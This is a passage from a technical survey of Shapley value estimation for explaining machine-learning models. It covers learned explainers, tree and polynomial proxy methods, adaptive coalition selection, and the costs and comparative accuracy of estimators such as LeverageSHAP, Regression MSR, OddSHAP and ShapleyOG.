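An explainer can also learn from finished but inaccurate attributions. Let φ̂ be a sampled estimate for explicand x, and let g(x) be the explainer's prediction. If the estimate is unbiased for every x, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\phi-g(x)\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\phi-\phi(x)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\phi(x)-g(x)\rVert^2$$

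The sampling noise raises the expected squared error by an amount that does not depend on g, so the best g still returns the Shapley values. In the three-feature game f = x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃, a single ordering gives either (1, 0, 2) or (1, 2, 0). An explainer trained with squared error on many such estimates would learn their average, (1, 1, 1), which is correct even though no single estimate equals it.

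Bias does not average out in this way, so an explainer trained on DeepSHAP attributions would learn DeepSHAP's errors. Noise is also a practical problem, because a flexible network with few training examples may fit it.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a text explainer of this kind. The method runs a sampling estimator, the most stable of those tested, on a set of texts, then trains BERT, a transformer language model, to predict the resulting scores by minimizing squared error. The trained BERT model explains a new text in one pass, without running the classifier again.

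### Transformers and recent applications

In 2022, Ian Covert, Chanwoo Kim and Su-In Lee adapted FastSHAP's objective to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from them. Their method hides a patch by blocking attention to it. They fine-tune the transformer on randomly masked images to get the masked surrogate, then train another transformer to predict the patches' attributions.

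*OperatorSHAP* (2026) extends learned explainers to neural operators, networks that learn to solve physical equations across a whole region of space. Its explainer was competitive with sampling estimators on most of the equations tested, and faster once trained. The same trained explainer also worked at every grid resolution, whereas sampling had to be redone at each one.

For linear equations, the continuous counterpart of the Shapley values has a known formula, so *OperatorSHAP* could check its explainer without another estimator. On the heat equation, the explainer matched the formula except for a spike at the point whose prediction it was explaining. The spike came from the neural operator, which passes the starting value at that point directly to its output, so the explanation was accurate for the flawed model.

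*GRAIL* (2026), a method for time series, shows how training a fast explainer can fail. The explainer learns from exact Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped features. A convolutional network applies the same operation at every time step, so it cannot by itself learn that a feature's importance depends on its position. Without an extra input marking the position, the explainer learned to output the average target for every input. Such an explainer could still have a low average error if attributions vary little between inputs, so a fair test should compare fast explainers with that constant average. With the extra input, the fast explainers were 33 to 257 times as fast as the exact method on average.

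*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) used learned explainers to compare removal rules at the millisecond speeds that production risk systems require. Using the same kind of explainer for every rule keeps computing conditions equal, but some rules may be harder to learn, so a difference between two explainers can reflect training error as well as the removal rule.

### When training pays for itself

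A learned explainer has a large initial cost and a very small cost per explanation. Let T be the training cost, c_sample the cost of one explanation by sampling, and c_learned the cost of one from the trained explainer. The learned explainer becomes cheaper after

$$n^*=\frac{T}{c_{\text{sample}}-c_{\text{learned}}}$$

explanations. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, Jethani and colleagues report 146 minutes of training for FastSHAP. KernelSHAP took 1.09 minutes per image and FastSHAP 0.00004, so FastSHAP became cheaper after about 135 images. The table gives break-even points calculated from their running times on one GPU.

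| Alternative to FastSHAP | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, absent regions set to zero | 1,530 images | 135 images |
| KernelSHAP with a masked surrogate | 720 images | 125 images |
| DeepSHAP | 130,000 images | 25,000 images |

The middle row includes only the time needed to train the explainer, because both methods need the surrogate. DeepSHAP is so fast that FastSHAP rarely saves enough time to make up for its training, so the reason to prefer FastSHAP over DeepSHAP would be accuracy or the choice of removal rule.

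The formula compares the methods fairly only if c_sample is the computation needed to match FastSHAP's accuracy. The KernelSHAP times come from the SHAP package's default settings, which use 2,440 coalitions for 196 regions. If 200 to 500 evaluations were enough to match FastSHAP, as they were with paired orderings on the tabular data, the break-even point would rise from 720 images to between 3,500 and 8,800.

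T should also include failed training runs and tuning. Retraining the original model changes the cooperative game, so the explainer must be retrained too, and the count of explanations restarts from zero. A lender that updates its model every month should therefore compare n* with the number of explanations it produces in a month. An application that must return each explanation within milliseconds may need a learned explainer even if it never reaches the break-even point.

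## Can a simpler model fitted to the coalition values improve the estimate?

Tree models have fast exact algorithms for computing Shapley values, but most black-box models do not. A proxy model makes these algorithms useful for any model. The user computes v(S) for a sample of coalitions, fits a simple model f that predicts v(S) from which features are present, and then computes the Shapley values of f exactly. The original model runs only in the first step.

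KernelSHAP fits a linear proxy, an additive game, to the coalition values. A proxy that can also represent interactions may give a more accurate estimate from the same number of coalition values. But the proxy's Shapley values must still be easy to compute, so most richer proxies are trees or polynomials.

### Trees as proxies

A tree proxy has d inputs, each 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The path to a leaf requires some features to be present and others to be absent. Interventional TreeSHAP solves this same one-leaf game, so its leaf credits apply unchanged, with a row of ones as the explicand and a row of zeros as the only background row.

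Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, used tree proxies to explain large language models, where the features may be hundreds of words and every model run is expensive. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Mask random subsets of the words and record the model's output for each.
2. Fit boosted trees to these outputs.
3. Convert the trees into a sum of Fourier terms and keep only the largest.
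4. Refit the coefficients of those terms to the recorded outputs, if cross-validation shows that this helps.

The Fourier term for a set of features T is χ_T(S) = (−1)^{|S∩T|}. It is 1 if S contains an even number of T's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. Every game is a weighted sum of these terms, and if F(T) is the coefficient of χ_T, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\text{ odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

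The three-feature game f = x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃ becomes

$$v=1-\tfrac12\chi_{1}-\tfrac12\chi_{2}-\tfrac12\chi_{3}+\tfrac12\chi_{23}$$

so each Shapley value is −2 × (−½) = 1. Dropping χ₂₃ would change none of them, but dropping χ₃, which has a coefficient of the same size, would reduce φ₃ to 0. In tests on film reviews and image captions, about 200 terms predicted the model's outputs as well as the full set did.

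Trees suit this task because they build interactions one feature at a time. A tree finds a three-way interaction most easily if one or two of the three features also have an effect of their own. Butler and colleagues found that language models usually meet this condition. When they took the largest Fourier terms and removed one feature from each, more than 80% of the remaining feature sets also had terms among the largest.

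A good overall fit doesn't guarantee accurate Shapley values. ProxySPEX weights every coalition equally when measuring fit. With 100 features, more than 99% of coalitions have between 35 and 65 members, but the Shapley formula gives those sizes less than a third of the total weight.

The conversion to Fourier terms can also be slow, because T trees of depth H can produce up to T·4ᴴ terms. For 100 trees of depth 10, that is up to about 100 million terms from at most 102,400 leaves. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conversion by working directly from the leaves, which was orders of magnitude faster. It also extends the leaf credits to interactions between features.

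### A bias that more data does not remove

The Shapley values of f equal those of v if f matches v on every coalition. Otherwise they may differ, even if the user has computed all 2ᵈ coalition values. Fumagalli and colleagues call this misspecification bias. It affects ProxySPEX and FourierSHAP, a method by Ali Gorji and colleagues that approximates the game with a small number of Fourier terms.

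For example, fit a tree of depth 2 to all eight coalition values of the three-feature game. All three features give equally good first splits, so suppose the tree splits on feature 2. It then splits on feature 3 if feature 2 is present and on feature 1 if it is absent. Each leaf returns the average of its two coalition values:

| Feature 2 | Next split | Leaf value |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Feature 1 absent | 0 |
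| Absent | Feature 1 present | 1 |
| Present | Feature 3 absent | 0.5 |
| Present | Feature 3 present | 2.5 |

The leaf credits add up to φ(f) = (0.5, 1, 1), but the true values are (1, 1, 1). Feature 1 gets only half its credit because the tree does not split on it when feature 2 is present. The fit already uses every coalition, so only a deeper tree or more trees could remove the error.

An additive proxy also cannot represent this game, but KernelSHAP's error disappears once it uses the values of all coalitions, because its best additive fit has the same Shapley values as the game. A tree model fitted to those values is not guaranteed to have the same Shapley values as the game.

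### Estimating what the proxy missed

Witter and colleagues remove the bias by correcting the proxy. By additivity,

$$\phi(v)=\phi(f)+\phi(v-f)$$

The first term is exact. Regression MSR estimates the second term with maximum sample reuse (MSR). The variance then depends on the squared values of v − f instead of v, so a better proxy makes the correction less noisy.

The next table applies this to the depth-2 tree. As in the earlier MSR example, each draw picks a coalition size from 0 to 3 with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. The last three columns show what each draw contributes to the correction.

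| S | v(S) | f(S) | v(S) − f(S) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

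The full coalition comes up a quarter of the time, and {2}, {1, 2} and {2, 3} each come up a twelfth of the time. The expected correction is therefore (1 + 1 + 2)/12 + 0.67/4 = 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for the other two features. Adding these corrections to (0.5, 1, 1) gives the true values, (1, 1, 1).

A small sample can give a result far from this. If four draws give ∅, {2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, the average correction is (0.42, −0.33, 0.42) and the estimate is (0.92, 0.67, 1.42). Feature 1 is nearly right, but the other two are now wrong, and the total squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.29. After n draws, the corrected estimate has a mean squared error of 1.58/n, so the correction reduces the error on average from the seventh draw. Without the proxy, MSR has an error of 23/n, so it needs about 15 times as many draws for the same accuracy.

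Thies and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments, where the correction generally improved Shapley value estimates but often worsened estimates of higher-order interactions. Their variance bound grows with log d for a single feature, but with d^{k−1} for interactions of order k ≥ 2. For interactions, they recommend the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 features, or for budgets much larger than d^{k−1}.

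### Why the correction needs fresh coalitions

The calculation above treats f as fixed before the draws. In practice, the user has one sample of coalition values and wants to use it for both the fit and the correction. This brings back some bias, because a model's errors are smaller on its training data than elsewhere. In the extreme case, a deep tree reproduces every training value exactly, so the correction is zero however large the tree's errors are on the other coalitions.

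Cross-fitting solves this by dividing the sample into k parts. For each part, Regression MSR fits a proxy to the other k − 1 parts and estimates the correction from the part left out. It then averages the k results. The estimate is unbiased because each correction uses only coalitions that its proxy was not fitted to. Witter and colleagues use k = 10, so each proxy is fitted to 90% of the sample. They also prove that, for fixed k and a fixed probability of failure, a budget proportional to d/ε keeps the squared error below ε times a weighted squared error of the worst proxy.

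Sampling without replacement requires a further adjustment. Suppose the user has drawn 512 of the 1,024 coalitions of a ten-feature game. Each proxy trains on about 461 of them, and its errors on those are already known. The 51 held-out coalitions should therefore represent only the 563 outside the proxy's training set. Using them to represent all 1,024 would overstate the errors of a closely fitted tree and bias the estimate again.

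Cross-fitting takes longer than reusing the whole sample because it trains ten proxies instead of one. The table compares the two methods for Shapley values with a budget of m = 40d.

| Proxy and number of features | Error when reusing the sample, relative to cross-fitting | Running time of cross-fitting, relative to reusing the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, fewer than 30 | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Trees, 30 or more | 2.1 | 5.5 |
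| Linear, fewer than 30 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Linear, 30 or more | 1.0 | 3.7 |

Cross-fitting roughly halved the error for tree proxies. It didn't help linear proxies, and on the smaller datasets it increased their error. A linear proxy has few coefficients and so cannot overfit much, and holding data back makes it somewhat less accurate.

The linear version without cross-fitting is in fact LeverageSHAP. For Shapley values, the MSR weight of coalition S for feature i can be written as

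$$\bigl(p_{|S|-1}+p_{|S|}\bigr)\Bigl(z_i-\frac{|S|}{d}\Bigr)$$

where zᵢ is 1 if i is in S and 0 otherwise. A constrained least-squares fit makes the weighted sum of its residuals times (zᵢ − |S|/d) equal to zero for every feature. This sum is also the MSR correction, so the correction vanishes and only the regression coefficients remain.

### Polynomials

PolySHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression. The user chooses a collection of feature sets, and each set T gets a coefficient that counts only when all of its members are present. The regression uses the same weights and the same constraint on the total as before. Each interaction's coefficient is then divided equally among its members:

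$$\hat\phi_i=\hat\beta_i+\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\hat\beta_T}{|T|}$$

When the sample includes every coalition, this gives the exact Shapley values for any choice of interactions, even if the polynomial does not match the game. This is because a least-squares fit is a projection onto the space of functions that the regression can represent. Since the polynomials include every additive game, projecting v onto the polynomials and then onto the additive games gives the same result as projecting v directly onto the additive games. KernelSHAP's regression is the direct projection, and its result is the Shapley values. Trees of limited depth do not form a space of this kind, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

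The choice of interactions does matter when the sample is small. Suppose the user of the three-feature game has only v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 0, v({3}) = 0 and the total, 3:

| Regression | Estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | (1.67, 0.67, 0.67) | 0.67 |
| PolySHAP with the pair {2, 3} | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| PolySHAP with the pair {1, 2} | (2, 1, 0) | 2 |

In each case, the single-feature values add up to 1, and the regression has to allocate the remaining 2. KernelSHAP spreads it over all three features, while PolySHAP assigns it to whichever pair the user included. If the sample contained all coalitions, PolySHAP would give (1, 1, 1) even with the wrong pair.

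Including every interaction up to a given order avoids having to choose which ones to include, but soon takes a lot of computation. With all pairs and triples, the number of coefficients is 4,525 for 30 features and 166,750 for 100. PolySHAP needs more coalition values than coefficients, and its running time grows with the square of the number of coefficients or faster. Stopping at pairs gives the same estimates as paired KernelSHAP.

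### Using trees to choose the terms

OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses a tree proxy to find a small set of useful interactions. It relies on the fact that the Shapley values depend only on the odd part of the game, the part that changes sign when each coalition is replaced by its complement. Products such as x₂·x₃ mix odd and even parts, but a Fourier term is odd if it involves an odd number of features and even otherwise. OddSHAP therefore works with Fourier terms and ignores the even ones:

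1. Compute the values of a paired sample of coalitions.
2. Fit boosted trees to them and extract the odd Fourier terms with the largest coefficients, as in ProxySPEX.
3. Fit a new regression that includes only those terms and the d single-feature terms, with KernelSHAP's weights and constraint.
4. Compute the Shapley values from the new coefficients.

The trees determine which terms to include, but not their coefficients. If the trees miss an important interaction, the estimate is less accurate for a given sample size, but its error still disappears once the sample includes every coalition.

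By default, OddSHAP allows one term for every ten coalition values, so a budget of 10,000 allows 1,000 terms. At that setting, its error was at most a sixth of LeverageSHAP's on every dataset in one test. Allowing many more terms eventually made the estimates worse because the regression began to overfit. If the budget is below 10d, there aren't enough values for even the single-feature terms, so OddSHAP returns the Shapley values of the trees, with the same misspecification bias as any other uncorrected tree proxy.

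### Letting the proxy choose the next coalition

All of these methods choose coalitions without using the values they have already computed, and their sampling rules treat coalitions of the same size alike. If only five of 50 features matter, many of the evaluated coalitions differ only in the other 45.

*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) chooses coalitions one at a time with a Gaussian process, which predicts each coalition's value, with an uncertainty, from the coalition's similarity to those already computed. The similarity of two coalitions starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor βⱼ < 1, learned from the data, for each feature j that is in only one of them. If βⱼ is 0.99, adding or removing feature j hardly changes the output, so there is little reason to compute the values of two coalitions that differ only in j.

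Shapley values are weighted sums of coalition values, so the Gaussian process also gives a normal distribution for φ. Its mean is the estimate. ShaplEIG picks the coalition whose value should reduce the uncertainty about φ the most, as measured by the expected information gain:

$$\text{gain}(S)=-\tfrac12\log\bigl(1-\rho^2(S)\bigr)$$

Here ρ²(S) is the share of the current uncertainty about v(S) that knowing φ would remove. This favours coalitions whose values are closely related to the Shapley values, rather than simply the most uncertain ones. In Rundel and colleagues' tests, picking the most uncertain coalition often did worse than picking at random.

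The gain depends on which coalitions ShaplEIG has already computed, but not directly on their values. The values affect later choices only through the factors βⱼ, which ShaplEIG has to refit as it goes. Without refitting, the user could work out the whole sequence of coalitions in advance. The final estimate has no misspecification bias, because a noiseless Gaussian process reproduces every value it is fitted to and so matches the game once it is fitted to all of them.

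Refitting took up to two minutes per step with 16 or fewer features and up to 25 minutes with about a hundred. This delay is acceptable when each coalition value requires retraining a model, but rarely when it requires only a prediction.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) made the approach much faster. It evaluates coalitions in complementary pairs and models only the odd part of the game, which halves the number of data points without changing the estimate for given factors. It refits the factors only when the number of coalition values reaches a power of two, and updates its earlier calculations between refits. On a crime dataset with 101 features, this cut the overhead for 2,048 coalition values from 18 hours to less than a minute. Across 15 games, ShapleyOG was 233 to 1,634 times as fast as ShaplEIG, and its average error was only about 3% higher.

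### Computing cost beyond the coalition values

In the table, T is the number of trees, H their depth, L the number of leaves per tree and d′ the number of regression coefficients. For the adaptive methods, t is the number of coalition values obtained so far, c the number of candidate coalitions and g the number of quadrature points.

| Method | Work in addition to computing v(S) |
|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | Fitting the trees, then up to T·4ᴴ Fourier terms |
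| Regression MSR with trees | Fitting k sets of trees, then O(d(TL + m)) for their Shapley values and the correction |
| PolySHAP | O(m·d′² + d′³) |
| OddSHAP | As for ProxySPEX, then about m³/200 operations for the regression |
| ShaplEIG | O(t³ + ct² + d⁴) per step, plus refitting |
| ShapleyOG | O(t³ + ct² + d²g²) per refitting step, on half the data, and much less in between |

OddSHAP's regression takes about a thousand times as long when the budget grows tenfold, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of terms for large budgets. ShapleyOG's overhead was less than a minute for 1,024 coalition values, even with 111 features, but about 15 minutes for 8,192 values in the larger games.

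Whether this overhead is worthwhile depends on how long each coalition value takes to compute. In Rundel and colleagues' comparison, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner than ShapleyOG when a value took 0.01 seconds. When a value took 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate than every non-adaptive method for the same total time. That comparison assumes that the model evaluates coalitions one after another. A user who can run thousands of coalitions in parallel would benefit less from ShapleyOG, because it must wait for each pair of values before choosing the next pair.

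## Which model-agnostic estimator is most accurate at a given budget?

The ranking depends mostly on how many coalition values the user can compute per feature. At about ten per feature, LeverageSHAP has roughly half the error of the KernelSHAP code in the SHAP library. From a few dozen per feature, methods that also fit interactions usually do better, and OddSHAP and ShapleyOG lead the most recent tests. But most of the models in these tests are tree ensembles, which already have fast exact algorithms, and most of the tests come from the developers of the winning method.

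Several of the comparisons measure error as ‖φ̂ − φ‖²/‖φ‖², the squared distance between the estimated and exact Shapley values divided by the squared length of the exact vector. A value of 0.01 means the error vector is 10% as long as the exact vector. If an estimator's variance falls in proportion to 1/m, doubling the budget about halves this measure.

### Pairing mattered more than the choice of method

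The 2022 review that sorted 24 algorithms by bias and variance also compared the main sampling methods. It used XGBoost models with 100 trees on three datasets: diabetes progression (10 features), five-year mortality in the NHANES survey (79) and the number of comments on a blog post (280). For each model, it estimated the Shapley values for one prediction against one baseline 100 times at each budget, and used Interventional TreeSHAP to compute the exact values.

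The table gives each method's variance with 100,000 coalition values, relative to paired KernelSHAP. At that budget, nearly all of the error was variance.

| Method | Diabetes, 10 features | NHANES, 79 features | Blog, 280 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| Permutation sampling, paired | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Permutation sampling | 2.0 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
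| IME, adaptive | 3.8 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| Multilinear sampling by feature, adaptive | 3.1 | 3.2 | 0.5 |

Paired KernelSHAP was the most accurate on the first two datasets, and the adaptive methods were the most accurate on the third. On the blog data, pairing cut KernelSHAP's variance by a factor of 13, while paired KernelSHAP and paired orderings differed by only 4%.

According to the review, the adaptive methods did best on the blog data because many of its features have contributions that hardly vary. The review's test with 100 dummy features supports this explanation. Neither adaptive method in the table used pairing, so adding it might make them more accurate.

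The diabetes column has little practical relevance. Its ten features have only 1,024 coalitions, so computing the Shapley values exactly would take about 1% of the evaluations that these estimators used. The review also explained only one prediction per dataset, and another prediction could have produced a different ranking of the estimators.

### LeverageSHAP against the SHAP library

Musco and Witter compared LeverageSHAP with two versions of KernelSHAP on eight datasets from the SHAP library. One version sampled coalitions independently, and the other was the library's own code, which uses pairing and limits repeated coalitions. They trained XGBoost models with 100 trees of depth 4 and again took the exact values from TreeSHAP.

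With ten coalition values per feature, the relative squared error averaged 0.053 for the basic version, 0.0085 for the library's version and 0.0044 for LeverageSHAP. The library's refinements therefore reduced the error by a factor of about six, and LeverageSHAP's error was about half that of the library's version.

LeverageSHAP's advantage varied widely between datasets. Its error was a twelfth of the library's on California house prices, which have eight features, but only 29% lower on NHANES. On crime data with 101 features, the typical error fell from about 15% of the vector's length to 12%. This useful gain took no extra model evaluations, but getting the error down to 1% would still require a far larger budget or a different method.

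### Tree proxies at 40 values per feature

Regression MSR fits a proxy model and then estimates what the proxy missed. Witter and colleagues tested it with tree proxies on eight datasets, with a budget of 40 coalition values per feature. They explained neural networks on the four datasets with fewer than 30 features, where they could evaluate every coalition, and random forests on the other four. The table shows how many times larger the other methods' errors were than Regression MSR's.

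| Dataset | Model | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP | LeverageSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Network | 245 | 90 | 31 |
| Forest fires | Network | 7.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Real estate | Network | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Bike sharing | Network | 9.5 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Breast cancer | Forest | 3.4 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| Independent features (synthetic) | Forest | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| NHANES | Forest | 802 | 393 | 279 |
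| Crime | Forest | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| **Ratio of average errors** | | **11** | **6.5** | **3.4** |

The paper's headline figures, in the bottom row, compare average errors, so the datasets with the largest errors influence them most. Bike sharing alone accounts for more than half of LeverageSHAP's average. The median of the eight ratios for LeverageSHAP is 2.9. Regression MSR lost only on the real-estate data, where every method's error was so small that the difference hardly matters.

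All four methods had small errors in absolute terms at this budget. The average errors correspond to about 1.2% of the vector's length for Regression MSR, 2.1% for LeverageSHAP, 3.0% for KernelSHAP and 3.8% for permutation sampling. A user who only wants to know which features have the largest attributions might not notice the difference.

The gap widens as the budget grows. Witter and colleagues found that a linear proxy's fit to the coalition values soon stopped improving, while tree proxies kept getting better. They also added noise to the coalition values, like the noise that arises when these values are estimated from a small background sample, and found that Regression MSR with trees was particularly resilient.

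### OddSHAP at 100 values per feature

Fumagalli and colleagues tested OddSHAP on eight games, explaining 30 predictions in each. Two games used neural networks: DistilBERT to score 14-word extracts from film reviews, and a vision transformer to classify images divided into 16 regions. The other six used XGBoost models, with marginal removal over 50 background rows.

The table gives average squared errors relative to LeverageSHAP, at about 100 coalition values per feature. Lower is better. The average ranks cover all eight games and include several methods that the table omits.

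| Method | Film reviews, 14 | Images, 16 | Real estate, 15 | Breast cancer, 30 | NHANES, 79 | Crime, 101 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.0015 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| Regression MSR | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 9.4 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 2.62 |
| LeverageSHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Uncorrected tree proxy | 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.10 | 13 | 1.1 | 7.1 | 5.00 |
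| Permutation sampling | 8.1 | 3.4 | 16 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.62 |
| PolySHAP, order 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0009 | 1.3 | – | – | – |
| Fractional factorial design | 21 | 15 | 0.005 | 0.02 | – | – | – |

OddSHAP came first on the four games with 60 or more features and second on the other four. Regression MSR beat it on both neural networks, PolySHAP beat it on the real-estate data, and the fractional factorial design beat it on the breast-cancer data. PolySHAP and the fractional factorial design have no results at this budget for the larger games, so OddSHAP was compared with fewer methods there.

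Methods that reuse every coalition value without fitting a model did poorly. Maximum sample reuse had an average rank of 7.75 and SVARM 6.75, and both had larger errors than permutation sampling on all six tree models.

On the film reviews, OddSHAP's error was 40% lower than LeverageSHAP's with 1,440 coalition values and at least 83% lower with 10,000. But 10,000 is 61% of the 16,384 coalitions in a 14-feature game. OddSHAP takes longer to run than LeverageSHAP, but it was still more accurate after accounting for running time, even when Fumagalli and colleagues assumed that each coalition value took only a millisecond to compute.

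The breast-cancer results conflict with those of Witter and colleagues. In their test, Regression MSR had a third of LeverageSHAP's error, but here it had nine times as much. The two tests used different models (a random forest and an XGBoost classifier), budgets, removal rules and proxy software. Any of these differences could explain the reversal, so a win on one dataset is weak evidence of how a method will do on another model, even one trained on the same data.

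PolySHAP's results also depend on the number of features. In an earlier test on 15 games, Fumagalli and colleagues found that PolySHAP with third-order interactions was the most accurate method on five tabular games with 8 to 30 features. With 60 or more features, the budget allowed only a small fraction of the possible third-order terms, and the improvement over KernelSHAP was modest.

### Designs that assume away high-order interactions

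A fractional factorial design is a small, fixed subset of all possible on-off combinations, chosen to reveal the effects of interest. Engineers use such designs when testing every combination of settings would take too long. For Shapley values, the settings are features, and each combination is a coalition.

The drawback is that some effects become indistinguishable, which statisticians call aliasing. Suppose a design for the three-feature game f = x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃ contains only the coalitions with an even number of features: ∅, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The Fourier terms χ₁ and χ₂₃ are equal on all four. Their coefficients are −½ and +½, which cancel, so the design's estimate of φ₁ is 0 instead of 1. A larger design can separate the low-order terms from each other, leaving them aliased only with high-order terms that the analyst assumes are zero.

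Like OddSHAP, the method Zhou and colleagues present in *Fast approximation of Shapley values through fractional factorial designs* (2025) uses the fact that even-order Fourier terms do not affect Shapley values. It also assumes that every interaction of order 5 or higher is zero, which leaves only terms of orders 1 and 3. The number of evaluations is fixed in advance and grows in proportion to d². If the assumption is wrong, the estimates are biased, and the user cannot reduce the bias by adding a few more coalitions to the design.

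Fumagalli and colleagues found that the method did very well on tree models and badly on neural networks. On the breast-cancer model, its error was about a seventh of OddSHAP's. It also beat OddSHAP on both synthetic models with 60 features, at the budgets its design requires, and roughly matched it on NHANES and crime. On the film reviews, its error was 21 times LeverageSHAP's.

To find out why, they used 100,000 coalition values to estimate each game's Fourier coefficients, then summed the squared coefficients at each order. Terms beyond order 5 were negligible for the tree models but substantial for both networks. Zhou and colleagues also offer a correction that uses extra sampling to reduce the bias, but it made the results worse on almost every game. The exception was the image model, where the corrected error was still about twice LeverageSHAP's.

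The method is therefore most accurate for tree ensembles, where it is usually unnecessary because TreeSHAP can compute exact Shapley values. It could still be useful for a tree model that the user can query but not inspect, such as a credit-scoring model that another company provides as an online service.

### When adaptive selection pays for itself

In November 2026, Rundel and colleagues compared ShapleyOG with six non-adaptive estimators, including OddSHAP, Regression MSR and LeverageSHAP. Their 15 games had 13 to 111 features and came from image and language models, boosted trees, and TabPFN-3, a neural network pretrained to predict from tabular data. They ran each game with 30 random seeds, at budgets from 256 to 8,192 coalition values.

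ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget. Its average rank was between 1.3 and 1.5, compared with 2.0 to 2.6 for OddSHAP. It matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations. On the five games with 64 or more features, its average rank was 1.0 at every budget.

The results on games with at most 20 features were less consistent. On forest-fire data with 13 features, ShapleyOG's average rank was never better than 3.1. On the adult-income data, its average rank worsened from 1.1 at the smallest budget to 2.6 at the largest, which covers half of all coalitions. Rundel and colleagues do not know which properties of these games put ShapleyOG at a disadvantage.

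These ranks ignore the time ShapleyOG spends choosing coalitions, about a minute in total for 2,048 values. If each value takes 0.1 seconds, the whole run takes about 265 seconds. OddSHAP would take 410 seconds, plus its own overhead, if it needed twice as many values for the same accuracy, the largest saving Rundel and colleagues report. If each value takes 0.01 seconds, ShapleyOG takes about 80 seconds and OddSHAP takes 41 plus overhead. This agrees with the measured threshold, which lies between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds per value.

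Marginal removal can push a fast model past that threshold. A model that takes a millisecond per run needs 0.1 seconds for one coalition value if it processes 100 background rows one at a time. Processing them as a batch could bring the time back below the threshold.

### Very small budgets

Below about ten coalition values per feature, some of the methods that do best at larger budgets lose their advantage. OddSHAP falls back on its uncorrected tree proxy. According to Witter and colleagues, Regression MSR is less accurate than KernelSHAP at low budgets, while ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP up to about five values per feature and less accurate beyond that.

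Regression can also fail outright. On the blog data in the 2022 review, paired KernelSHAP with 500 coalition values had about 6,000 times the variance of permutation sampling. This is probably because 500 values make only 250 pairs, and a paired regression on 280 features needs at least 279 pairs to determine its coefficients.

ShapleyOG still ranked first with only 256 coalition values for 111 features, or 2.3 per feature. Its fixed starting set used 224 of them on the empty and full coalitions, each feature alone, and each coalition missing one feature. The algorithm chose only the remaining 32, so most of the advantage at this budget probably comes from the starting set and the Gaussian process rather than adaptive selection.

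### Do tree models favour tree proxies?

Measuring an estimator's error requires the exact Shapley values. With more than about 20 features, evaluating every coalition takes too long, so getting exact values usually means explaining a tree ensemble. This could give an unfair advantage to methods that fit tree proxies. Under baseline removal, a tree that splits on the presence or absence of features can represent each leaf of the original model exactly, so with enough data a tree proxy could reproduce the whole game. In the PolySHAP paper, Fumagalli and colleagues say that Regression MSR has this inherent advantage because all their tabular games use tree-based models.

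The results only partly support this. Regression MSR beat LeverageSHAP on three of the four networks in its developers' own test, and came first on both networks in the OddSHAP test. It also lost to LeverageSHAP on two of the six tree models in that test. Tree proxies can therefore work well for networks too, at least for small games. Testing on tree models more clearly favours the fractional factorial design, which would look like one of the best methods if the tests had included only tree models.

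### Neural-network games are small

The network games in these comparisons have at most about 20 features, because researchers had to evaluate every coalition to get the exact Shapley values. They therefore cut reviews to 14 words and divided images into 9 to 16 regions. A budget of 8,192 covers an eighth of all coalitions when there are 16 features, but any feasible budget covers almost none of them when there are 196, the number of image regions in the FastSHAP experiments.

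The results for tree models with about 100 features do not fill this gap, because those games have few high-order interactions. A 100-word text may have many more, and too many for a proxy to learn from a few thousand coalitions. Few tests have therefore compared the accuracy of estimators on large network games, although this is where users most need a model-agnostic method.

### Who ran the tests

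R. Teal Witter co-wrote the papers that introduced LeverageSHAP, Regression MSR, PolySHAP, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG, and Fabian Fumagalli co-wrote the last three. In each paper, the new method beat the group's earlier ones. Developers know how to get the best out of their own method, and in the ShapleyOG test, for example, all the rivals ran with a software library's default settings. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the code for the first four methods is public.

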